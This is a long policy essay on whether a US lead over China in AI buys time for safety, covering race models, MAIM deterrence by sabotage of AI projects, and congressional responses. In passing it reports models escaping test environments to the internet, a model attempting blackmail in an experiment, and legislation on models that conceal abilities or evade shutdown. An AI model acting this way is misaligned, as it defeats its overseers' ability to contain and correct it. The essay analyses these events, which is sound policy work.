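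Amodei was right to distinguish between speeding up and holding China back, because both can widen the US lead but only the second adds time before China reaches a dangerous level of AI. Suppose the United States would reach that level in 24 months and China in 30. If the United States speeds up by six months, its lead grows from six months to 12, but China still arrives in month 30. If the United States delays China by six months instead, its lead also grows to 12 months, and China arrives in month 36.

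Speeding up leaves more of that time for studying the dangerous system itself, which may be more useful than studying its weaker predecessors. But researchers get less time with each predecessor, and *Against racing to AGI* adds that fierce competition draws people and AI systems away from safety research.

### How a lead affects safety in theory

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of this trade-off. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where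 *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore choose safety as high as Δ/*e* without giving the second team a reason to undercut it. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.2 means an 80 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.5 means a 50 per cent chance.

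This supports reducing enmity as strongly as it supports building a lead, since halving *e* does as much good as doubling Δ. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the follower's matters at this step. If an American team leads, the follower's enmity is how bad Beijing thinks an American victory would be. If chip controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised Beijing's enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader could maintain a safety level of 0.4 both before and after. Talk of American dominance could also cancel the safety gained from a bigger lead by raising Beijing's enmity.

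The number of teams and what they know also matter. The table applies the model's formulas to a case with maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, so skill can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
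| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams are a problem for the American plan to use a lead for safety, because the United States has several leading AI companies. The lead that matters in the model is the gap between the first team and the second, and the closest rival to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is usually American. Chip controls on China don't widen that gap. American companies could use the national lead for safety together only if a rule bound them all, and Amodei told ChinaTalk that a law could do this.

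In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing rivals' progress is dangerous because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions. Other models have the opposite result. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes recent work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model each choose their own safety level and make no agreement, so its result is a poor guide to whether inspections under an agreement would help.

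In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, uses the 2013 model to argue against Anthropic. He doubts that a large American lead is necessarily safer, and quotes a finding that extra teams sometimes reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. But that finding is about the number of teams, not the size of the lead. When every team's capability is known, a larger lead does make the leader safer in the model, as Anthropic assumes.

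### How long the lead is, and whether it can last

In May 2026 Anthropic put American models "at least several months ahead" of the best Chinese ones and called such estimates uncertain. VandeHei reported a gap of six months in September. Amodei and Aschenbrenner had in mind a slowdown of the same length for safety work, which would leave the United States with no lead. The US lead is therefore not yet long enough for the plan to work by its supporters' own standards.

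Nobody knows how much time would be enough. Gan models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies complete it in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule serving their joint interest would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent. The extra 51 months are more than twice the longest lead that Anthropic hopes for.

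A shorter delay could still help a great deal. Gan sets up the model so that a 12-month pause lowers the risk from 75 per cent to 40. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are illustrative rather than measured. In the model, an extra month of delay helps only if safety researchers learn enough in it to outweigh another month of living with a dangerous system.

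Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, doubt that any country can build a long lead, because knowledge about AI leaks to rivals. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said little about its methods. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Rivals also learn through distillation, espionage and hiring each other's staff. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too. Arbel and Tokson also see no point at which one side has won, since each can go on adding capabilities.

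Hardware is much harder for rivals to copy than ideas are. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced lithography for decades, because both need huge investment and skills that are hard to write down. They accept that a lasting lead in AI might come from chips, data centres and electricity. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. More computing power also lets a company run more experiments, which helps it discover better methods.

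The large US advantage in hardware has produced a lead of only about half a year, which is awkward for supporters of chip controls. Anthropic blames distillation, smuggling and rented chips, and cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in data centres in Southeast Asia. If those are the causes, better enforcement should widen the lead. But the evidence so far also fits the explanation that ideas leak too fast for hardware to make up the difference, in which case the lead will stay short.

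AI that improves itself could make even a short lead more valuable. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein 2026) reports that AI models were writing 80 per cent of Anthropic's code by June 2026, and that the company's typical engineer was producing eight times as much code per day as two years earlier. Arbel and Tokson expect self-improvement to run into diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity, so that rivals catch up once their own systems start improving themselves. But when progress speeds up, a rival that stays six months behind falls further behind in ability. If AI came to advance as much in six months as it once did in four years, a six-month lead would be as large as a four-year lead once was. The leader would then have more to lose from each month it spent on safety.

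### What the winner would get

Aschenbrenner's model for a decisive advantage is the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could make a war just as one-sided, and might even let the leading country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

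Arbel and Tokson are sceptical that AI would give a decisive advantage, partly because many of China's nuclear systems aren't connected to networks that an AI could attack. ChinAI adds that armed forces took decades to absorb electricity. That history is good evidence about technologies that people had to install and learn to use, but weaker evidence about AI that could do much of the installing itself. A decisive advantage is hard to dismiss, but the case for it rests on analogies.

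There is more evidence for the belief that a Chinese victory would be worse. Anthropic points to China's AI surveillance in Xinjiang and to the safety record of Chinese companies. By Anthropic's count, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. US government testers found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when they used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

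But which country builds advanced AI first matters less if nobody can control it. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Brakel (2024) replied to Aschenbrenner that an American AI that wiped out humanity would kill Americans too. Brakel was then policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Its president, Max Tegmark, argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei's strategy goes against America's own security interests. Their objection counts most against speeding up US development, since someone who shares their fear could still want to slow China down.

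An American victory would also carry political dangers. Amodei worries that any government with an automated army could use it to entrench its power, and he wants to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States. His preference for an American lead depends partly on legal limits that Congress has not yet passed.

### A deal or an attack

Aschenbrenner expects China to negotiate once it knows it will lose. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, think the best time for a deal is when neither side knows who will win. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead should run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race, because each has a serious chance of being shot.

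Goldstein and Salib concede that AI may not resemble a footrace. If each step ahead makes the next one more valuable, as it might with self-improving AI, the leader has more reason to race the further ahead it gets. A large lead might therefore not make the United States more careful. But they also point out that two countries that are nearly tied gain the least from extra effort, because each can match the other.

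Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, equal shares of the profits and equal control. If both governments were confident that the laboratory had the world's best models, they would need to know less about everyone else's. But they would still have to be sure that nobody was hiding a better one. Congress would also have to accept China getting the most powerful AI at the same time as the United States.

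Aschenbrenner argues that cheating would be too tempting in a deal between equals. The nuclear cuts of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of weapons, so a few hidden ones made little difference. If a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, one secret project could overturn an agreement. Fear of a shared disaster might not be enough to stop the race either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the players race however large the catastrophe would be. It would harm both of them whoever caused it, so it doesn't affect how each compares going first with going second. A close race may give both countries a reason to want a deal, but they would still need a way to enforce it.

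A large lead is also dangerous, because China might attack if it believed that the US was about to gain a permanent advantage. Brakel, Arbel and Tokson, and Goldstein and Salib all warn of this. Aschenbrenner wants to offer China a deal partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western projects. But China would find it hard to believe a promise of non-interference that the US could soon break without consequences.

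The United States once offered terms from a position of overwhelming strength. In 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, it offered to give them up after an international authority had taken control of atomic energy and begun inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb in 1949. Moscow had reason to think it could catch up, as Beijing does now. Aschenbrenner could reply that the United States should wait to offer terms until China has no hope of catching up, but Beijing would be most tempted to attack at that point.

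Anthropic thinks engagement with China on AI safety works best when the US has a large advantage, but the two countries agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI when the US led by only about half a year. The US might need more leverage to get stricter terms, though Ding warns that tighter chip controls could damage cooperation, especially if an agreement relied on devices in the chips to verify compliance.

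### Has any leader spent its lead on safety?

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, that it resumed frontier training with no live internet access and a central system for halting jobs. It had stopped because of a containment failure that had nothing to do with China. Eleven days is about 6 per cent of a six-month lead, so OpenAI risked little against Chinese companies. It risked more against its American rivals because, as Arbel and Tokson note, the leading labs swap places in the rankings almost monthly. The pause shows that a company can stop briefly without a two-year lead, at least when it has a specific fault to fix.

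Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, is a better example of a lead providing time for safety work. In April 2026 the company gave the model only to selected partners so they could repair their software first. With access to the model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Firefox users would have been less safe if a Chinese company had released an equally capable model for anyone to download that month.

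However, while Anthropic used its lead to delay a release, it kept developing better models. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), proposed that whichever company has the best model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. The frontier would then stop advancing. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down himself. He was pointing out that Anthropic had done the opposite, by using its best model for its own frontier research and restricting others' use of it for such research.

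In June 2026 Anthropic called for "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", Scientific American reported. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*. Its reason was that whoever continued while others paused "could inherit the lead". This is quite different from using six months of a lead to slow down alone. Gordon Goldstein notes that the company's discussion of managing self-improving AI never mentions China, although no worldwide pause could work without it.

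Critics doubted that Anthropic meant it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused the company of warning about the end of humanity and then racing ahead. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said it wanted people to discuss an option that it didn't plan to take, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. Both were guessing at the company's motives. A company that stopped alone might achieve little in any case. In Gan's model, when one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring.

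The US government could impose such a rule on American companies, but it has not tried to limit their speed. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast they may develop AI. Gan expects the companies to keep racing as fast as before, because each still gains as much by speeding up.

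Amodei wants Congress to go further. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he proposes mandatory outside testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, with government power to block models that fail. He proposed this in June 2026, when his own company put the American lead at "at least several months", well short of the two years he had spoken of in 2025. He evidently thinks even this shorter lead leaves time for tests that delay some releases.

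## Can advocates call AI itself a security threat without feeding the race?

Amodei and Aschenbrenner want the United States to stay ahead of China so that it has time to make AI safe. Other AI-risk advocates call AI a national security threat without making China the main danger. They warn about an AI that escapes its developers' control, an agent that attacks a water company, or a terrorist who uses a model to help engineer a pathogen. Officials in both Washington and Beijing could fear these things, so the argument ought to favour cooperation. But an official who hears that superintelligence could shut down power grids may also decide that his country should build it first.

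### Mark Beall's two races

In June 2025 Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who handles government affairs for the AI Policy Network, made the argument to a hawkish audience, the House Select Committee on China. In written testimony, he said America was in two AI races with China. America could win the first, a familiar contest for commercial and military advantage. The second, a race to superintelligence, "cannot be won – only survived", and he described it as "humanity against time and our own creation". He warned that superintelligence built by any country under present conditions might destroy electrical grids or develop incurable viruses.

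Beall called his programme "protect, promote, and prepare". To protect American technology, he argued, Washington should stop Chinese military researchers from buying or stealing it. To promote it, Washington should deregulate, get American AI to allies before they have to choose China's, and cut the time it takes to get AI to soldiers and spies from months or years to days. To prepare, it should open a narrow dialogue with Beijing on superintelligence. If the two countries could check each other's compliance, "then maybe there could be a deal".

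Most of the questions Beall got at the House Select Committee on China hearing were about protecting technology. According to a summary of the hearing, John Moolenaar asked him about chip smuggling, Dusty Johnson about data centres abroad and Ashley Hinson about espionage. Beall went along with this focus, telling Hinson that DeepSeek was a "Sputnik moment" and urging Congress to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips through the cloud. Only Seth Moulton asked him how countries might begin to agree on rules. Beall suggested starting with strategic stability, lethal autonomous weapons and superintelligence.

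The same week, Moolenaar published an "America First" framework for AI. According to the House Select Committee on China, he wanted companies to train all frontier models inside the United States and countries that benefit from American AI to refuse military agreements with China. Neither demand reflects Beall's second race, though Moolenaar had presumably settled on both before he heard Beall speak.

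In 2026, Beall's group and another advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI, backed a House bill that better reflected his warning. It would create an AI "kill switch". According to an article posted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, the homeland security secretary could slow or shut down a dangerous model after consulting the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary. The triggers include a model that conceals its abilities or evades a shutdown order, conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, and loss of control. These triggers depend on what an AI does, not on which country built it. But the bill gives powers to American officials and would not by itself bring about the talks Beall wanted.

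The weakest point in Beall's argument is the distinction between the two races. The same companies compete in both, with the same chips and often the same models. If the Pentagon buys more AI faster, some of the money will pay for research towards superintelligence. Beall told the committee that the danger starts when an AI can build its own successors. That threshold is usable in principle, but companies may cross it gradually, as AI writes more and more of their code. A government that wants to win one race and stop the other would need to know how close a company was to that threshold, and be willing to stop a model that its own armed forces wanted.

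### Deterrence by sabotage

Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had done as much as almost anyone to spread the race frame. In March 2025, two months after Wang's newspaper advertisement about winning the "AI War", they and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no country should try to win a race to superintelligence. They treated rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI as three threats to national security. They thought governments could deter rival states with the threat of retaliation, much as they had deterred nuclear rivals.

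A US crash project to build superintelligence would endanger China if the United States lost control of the result, and would leave China at its mercy if it kept control. Beijing would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, and several ways to try. Spies could find out what the project is doing. Hackers or bribed employees could corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary bad luck. If that didn't work, China could openly attack the cooling or power supply, and as a last resort fire missiles at the data centre. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project, and since both countries know this, neither should start one.

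The three men call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the moratorium, and neither side could be sure the other had stopped. They also reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because satellites could easily spot it and China would act against it.

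The earlier game gives a rough idea of how likely sabotage must be to deter racing. Racing alone was worth 5 and mutual restraint was worth 4, so a state did better by racing even if it was certain its rival would hold back. Suppose the rival can sabotage the project with probability *q*, and a sabotaged project leaves its owner with 1. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth 5 − 4*q*. This is less than the 4 from mutual restraint once *q* is above 1/4, so sabotage can deter racing without being certain to succeed.

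MAIM leaves room for an agreement, but one that rests on the threat of sabotage. A country that fears sabotage has a reason to let inspectors in, because they can show a worried rival that a data centre is only serving ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do some of the inspecting, by examining a company's code and reporting only whether the company is keeping the rules. They also want both sides to make clear which actions would bring which response, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1972, when they limited their missile defences so that each remained open to attack by the other.

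Sabotage may not stay easy. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that MAIM would slow both countries down, but warns that AI projects might become very resistant to hacking and other covert interference, leaving only the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. That is a good answer about missiles but not about software, because AI companies could use models like Mythos Preview to find and fix the security holes in their own systems. If *q* fell to 0.1 in the game, racing would be worth 4.6, again more than restraint.

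It is also much harder to see when a country has gone too far. Everyone can recognise a missile launch, but a training run for superintelligence looks from the outside like a training run for a better coding assistant. Under MAIM, any rival that believes a project is too risky may attack it, so a mistaken belief could be enough to start a conflict. China is behind, and it might see any large American data centre as a threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* also urges states to expand their means of attacking AI projects, which would recreate the security dilemma the plan is meant to escape, because to the other side it would look like preparation for a first strike.

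The hardest part of the strategy to sell in Congress would be its requirement that China be able to sabotage American projects. The Senate accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972 when it approved the treaty on missile defences, but the United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002. The strategy's other two parts are much easier to sell: keeping chips and dangerous models from terrorists and small hostile states, and strengthening American industry and the armed forces, partly by making more chips at home. A member of Congress could vote for chip tracking and new chip factories, cite *Superintelligence Strategy* for both, and never mention deterrence. The paper makes this easier because its example of how better enforcement would catch smugglers is a facility in Singapore that sends chips to China.

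### Bernie Sanders and the Chinese scientists

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, argued for cooperation with much less talk of strength. On 29 April 2026 he hosted a livestreamed discussion of about 75 minutes at the Capitol and called AI "a runaway train with no brakes", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The panellists, listed by Pekingnology, included Max Tegmark and David Krueger from the American side. The Chinese scientists Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi, who works at an AI safety institute in Beijing, joined online.

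Xue wanted people to drop the "inaccurate narrative" of a race between the United States and China. He acknowledged the rivalry but thought the countries could keep "safe zones" for work on AI safety, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). Tegmark said people from across the political spectrum now wanted something done about AI, and joked about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", referring to Sanders and the Trump ally Steve Bannon.

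Particle News reported that Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a national security threat because of the panel. Fox News said the Chinese guests had ties to China's science ministry and supported Beijing's preferred approach to governing AI. Other critics linked the event to Sanders's proposed pause on new data centres, which they thought would make America lose its lead.

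The concern about the guests has some basis, because scholars who advise the Chinese government are unlikely to criticise it in front of American senators. A panel like this therefore gives a partial view of Chinese thinking. But American officials would have to persuade or learn from these same scholars if the two governments worked together on safety. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

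Within a week there were reports that the White House and Beijing might put AI on the agenda for Trump's May summit with Xi. Sanders welcomed this and, in his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, asked the two leaders to let top scientists share technical information and draw up "AI redlines" for dangerous behaviour. His panel probably had little influence on the agenda, since governments plan summits well ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised Sanders for inviting the Chinese scientists, but by September he was leading AI talks with China. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that Sanders had arranged an hour with Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra for senators of both parties on 16 September.

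Republicans gave Beall a polite hearing but attacked Sanders, although both men wanted the United States to talk to China about superintelligence. Beall's security framing is one possible reason. Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI works with conservative audiences, told Axios that Washington must talk to China "from a position of strength" and that the Chinese Communist Party was "obviously" an adversary. But Beall also offered Republicans chip controls, deregulation and a faster military build-up, while Sanders proposed a halt to data centres and invited two guests from Beijing. Sanders is also one of the country's best-known left-wing politicians, so the contrast doesn't show that security language alone would have protected him.

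### What lawmakers took from the warnings

The AI Safety Institute shows how an institution built for safety can be redirected toward competition with China when hawks take it up. In May 2025 Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the Commerce Department to have the institute assess the strengths and weaknesses of the best Chinese models, compare them with American ones, help companies prevent theft, and prepare for ways the competition might develop. According to the House Select Committee on China, their aim was "enduring U.S. dominance in frontier AI development". Less than two weeks later, the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The AI Action Plan then assigned the centre to evaluate Chinese models, including for Communist Party propaganda.

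CAISI had released five reports on Chinese models by August 2026, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. The first major one, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI found that an AI agent built on DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an outsider. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, concluded that "American AI dominates".

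Later reports were less favourable to the United States. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* notes that the newer DeepSeek model was cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and found that it refused fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models did but seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese models.

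In July 2026 the centre and its British counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying (CAISI, 2026). This work is useful to anyone worried about AI itself, because hackers in any country can download Kimi K3 and the joint test shows that two governments can assess a new model within days.

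The headline findings on DeepSeek and Kimi K3 concern the models' capabilities, how easily people can misuse them and, for DeepSeek, whose propaganda it repeats. They don't cover the danger of a model acting against its own developers. That danger came up in August, when Kimi K3 escaped a testing environment and reached the open internet. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House China committee, wrote to Lutnick about the escape and asked how the department would prevent future Chinese releases from causing similar incidents. He also complained that the centre had lost two leaders since April, one of them after four days, and had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda.

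Khanna's question is reasonable, but it frames loss of control as a Chinese problem. A month later, OpenAI paused its frontier training because a research model had gained limited internet access. Unlike a rule about Chinese releases, a rule requiring developers to contain their models during tests would have covered both cases.

The hawks treated the danger in much the same way in their largest investigation of AI in 2026. In November, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, published the results of a seven-month inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models. They had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They compared the models to the Huawei equipment that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove, and thought the models would be harder to trace because anyone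 can copy, adapt and rename them.

Moolenaar and Garbarino described dangers from the technology. They cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, and noted that users could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. But none of their five main findings concerns AI escaping human control. The closest is a warning that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. American models may do so too. In 2025, Jack Clark told Moolenaar's committee that his company's model had attempted blackmail in an experiment. The chairmen wrote that America was "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" and presented this as an achievement that Beijing was stealing. They recommended an American alternative to the Chinese models, better tracking of where companies use them, and work with allies.

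Some hawks did talk about loss of control, though. In a letter of 14 May 2026, Jim Banks asked how the government could assess models for "loss of control to AI systems themselves" and for automated AI research, as well as for hacking and military uses (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). He listed these alongside competition with China, not as part of it. In 2025, Josh Hawley, who had proposed cutting AI ties with China, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced models. Biometric Update reports that the tests would cover loss of control and "scheming behavior" as well as weaponisation by foreign adversaries.

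So some hawks did take up the warnings, but mostly as a reason for domestic testing. Banks went furthest and also seemed open to limited talks with Beijing.

### Does security language help?

Supporters of the security argument say it reaches people whom other appeals don't. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025) told AI researchers that a cultural divide between Silicon Valley and Washington had left legislators unprepared for AGI. He wanted to combine "acceleration and altruism" and urged technologists to join the government. At the House hearing a month later, he presented regulation in terms that Republicans might accept. He argued that overregulation had left the country without enough nuclear power, and that "smart guardrails" now could prevent a similar overreaction to AI (Fox Business, *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*).

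Banks's letter is the best evidence that a hawk can take the danger seriously, but it may be weak evidence that advocates can persuade one. He wrote it after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, which could find thousands of security holes, and he called the model "an excellent opportunity" to revisit AI policy. The model's abilities may have influenced him more than anyone's choice of words.

Critics of the security argument fear that listeners will accept that AI is a threat but ignore the call for a treaty. Their best example is the House hearing. People there and afterward seem to have taken from Beall's testimony whichever part they already cared about. Beall said nobody could win the race to superintelligence, but members asked him about smuggling. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation", a comparison that makes sense only if the goal is to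 build it first. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, a more sympathetic listener quoted in thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thought the hearing had revealed both a commercial race and the risk that any country could lose control of superintelligence.

That is weaker than the critics' claim. To show that security arguments feed the race, critics would need a case in which a lawmaker became keener to race after hearing one, and the record contains no clear example. Moolenaar wanted chip controls before he met Beall, and the members who asked about smuggling were taking up Beall's own recommendation. The more likely harm is that advocates make hawks more credible and get little in return. A senator can now support a chip ban as a safety measure and feel he has dealt with the risk.

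An American president has given up a weapon before because the weapon itself was a danger. In 1969 Richard Nixon ended the country's biological weapons programme without waiting for Moscow to do the same. His advisers doubted that a nuclear power needed such weapons, and worried that American research would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. Three years later the two superpowers signed a ban, but it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. Nixon's decision shows that security arguments can lead to restraint, though the Soviet expansion illustrates why Beall wanted verification. AI is a harder case because Nixon's generals hardly wanted the weapons he gave up.

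### A test for security arguments

Anyone who hears AI described as a security threat can ask who or what the threat is, whether the remedy would work if China adopted it too, and whether the speaker would still support it if the United States were behind.

China's government has the same reason as the United States to fear an AI that nobody controls, but not a threat defined as China itself. Testing whether models can help people make bioweapons works better when both countries do it, whereas only one country can be first to superintelligence. A speaker who values caution for its own sake, and not only while America is ahead, would still argue for it if the United States were in second place.

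The table applies the test to three statements: Senator Jim Banks's case for the AI OVERWATCH Act, published by his office; Clark's argument in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025); and Beall's testimony.

| Statement | Who or what is the threat? | Does the remedy work if China adopts it too? | Would it hold if the US were behind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks: America is in "an AI arms race" whose winner will decide "global military superiority" | China | No. If each side denies the other technology, neither side's AI becomes safer | Partly. Denying chips could still slow China, but there would be no American dominance to protect |
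| Clark: winning is "necessary but not sufficient"; the US must also get safety right | China and unsafe AI | Safety work, yes. Winning, no | Unclear. The US might have to catch up before it could be careful |
| Beall: the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" | Superintelligence, especially in hostile hands | A verified deal, yes. Faster military adoption, no | The deal, yes. A race that nobody can win is no reason to catch up |

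Banks plainly argues for racing. He may be right that America needs to win, but an AI-risk advocate shouldn't count his statement as support for caution. Clark's position is harder to judge because he wants both winning and safety. A listener could agree with him completely, decide that winning is the urgent part, and leave safety for later. Beall's warning about superintelligence does well on all three questions, but two thirds of his programme does not. An advocate who uses his argument has to decide whether to support the military build-up as well.

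A good score doesn't make a proposal wise or popular. Sanders's red lines for dangerous AI pass easily, yet he was called a threat to national security over his panel. MAIM could start a war, but it also passes because it targets any country's reckless project, depends on both sides being able to use it, and would appeal most to the country that was behind. A proposal can also score poorly and still be right. If a Chinese victory would be much worse than an American one, denying China chips could be justified even though it does nothing for cooperation.

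The third question is also easy to answer dishonestly, because nobody can hold a senator to a claim about what he would have done if the United States had been behind China. It is more revealing to ask what he would agree to now, such as letting Chinese inspectors check an American data centre if Americans could check a Chinese one.

The test works best on individual statements, because the same politician can make one that does badly on it and another that does well. When Banks asked in his letter how the government would detect a loss of control to AI systems, he described a danger that Chinese officials could share and a kind of testing that both countries could do. An advocate who wants his vote for a safety agreement would do better to start from that letter than from his chip bill.
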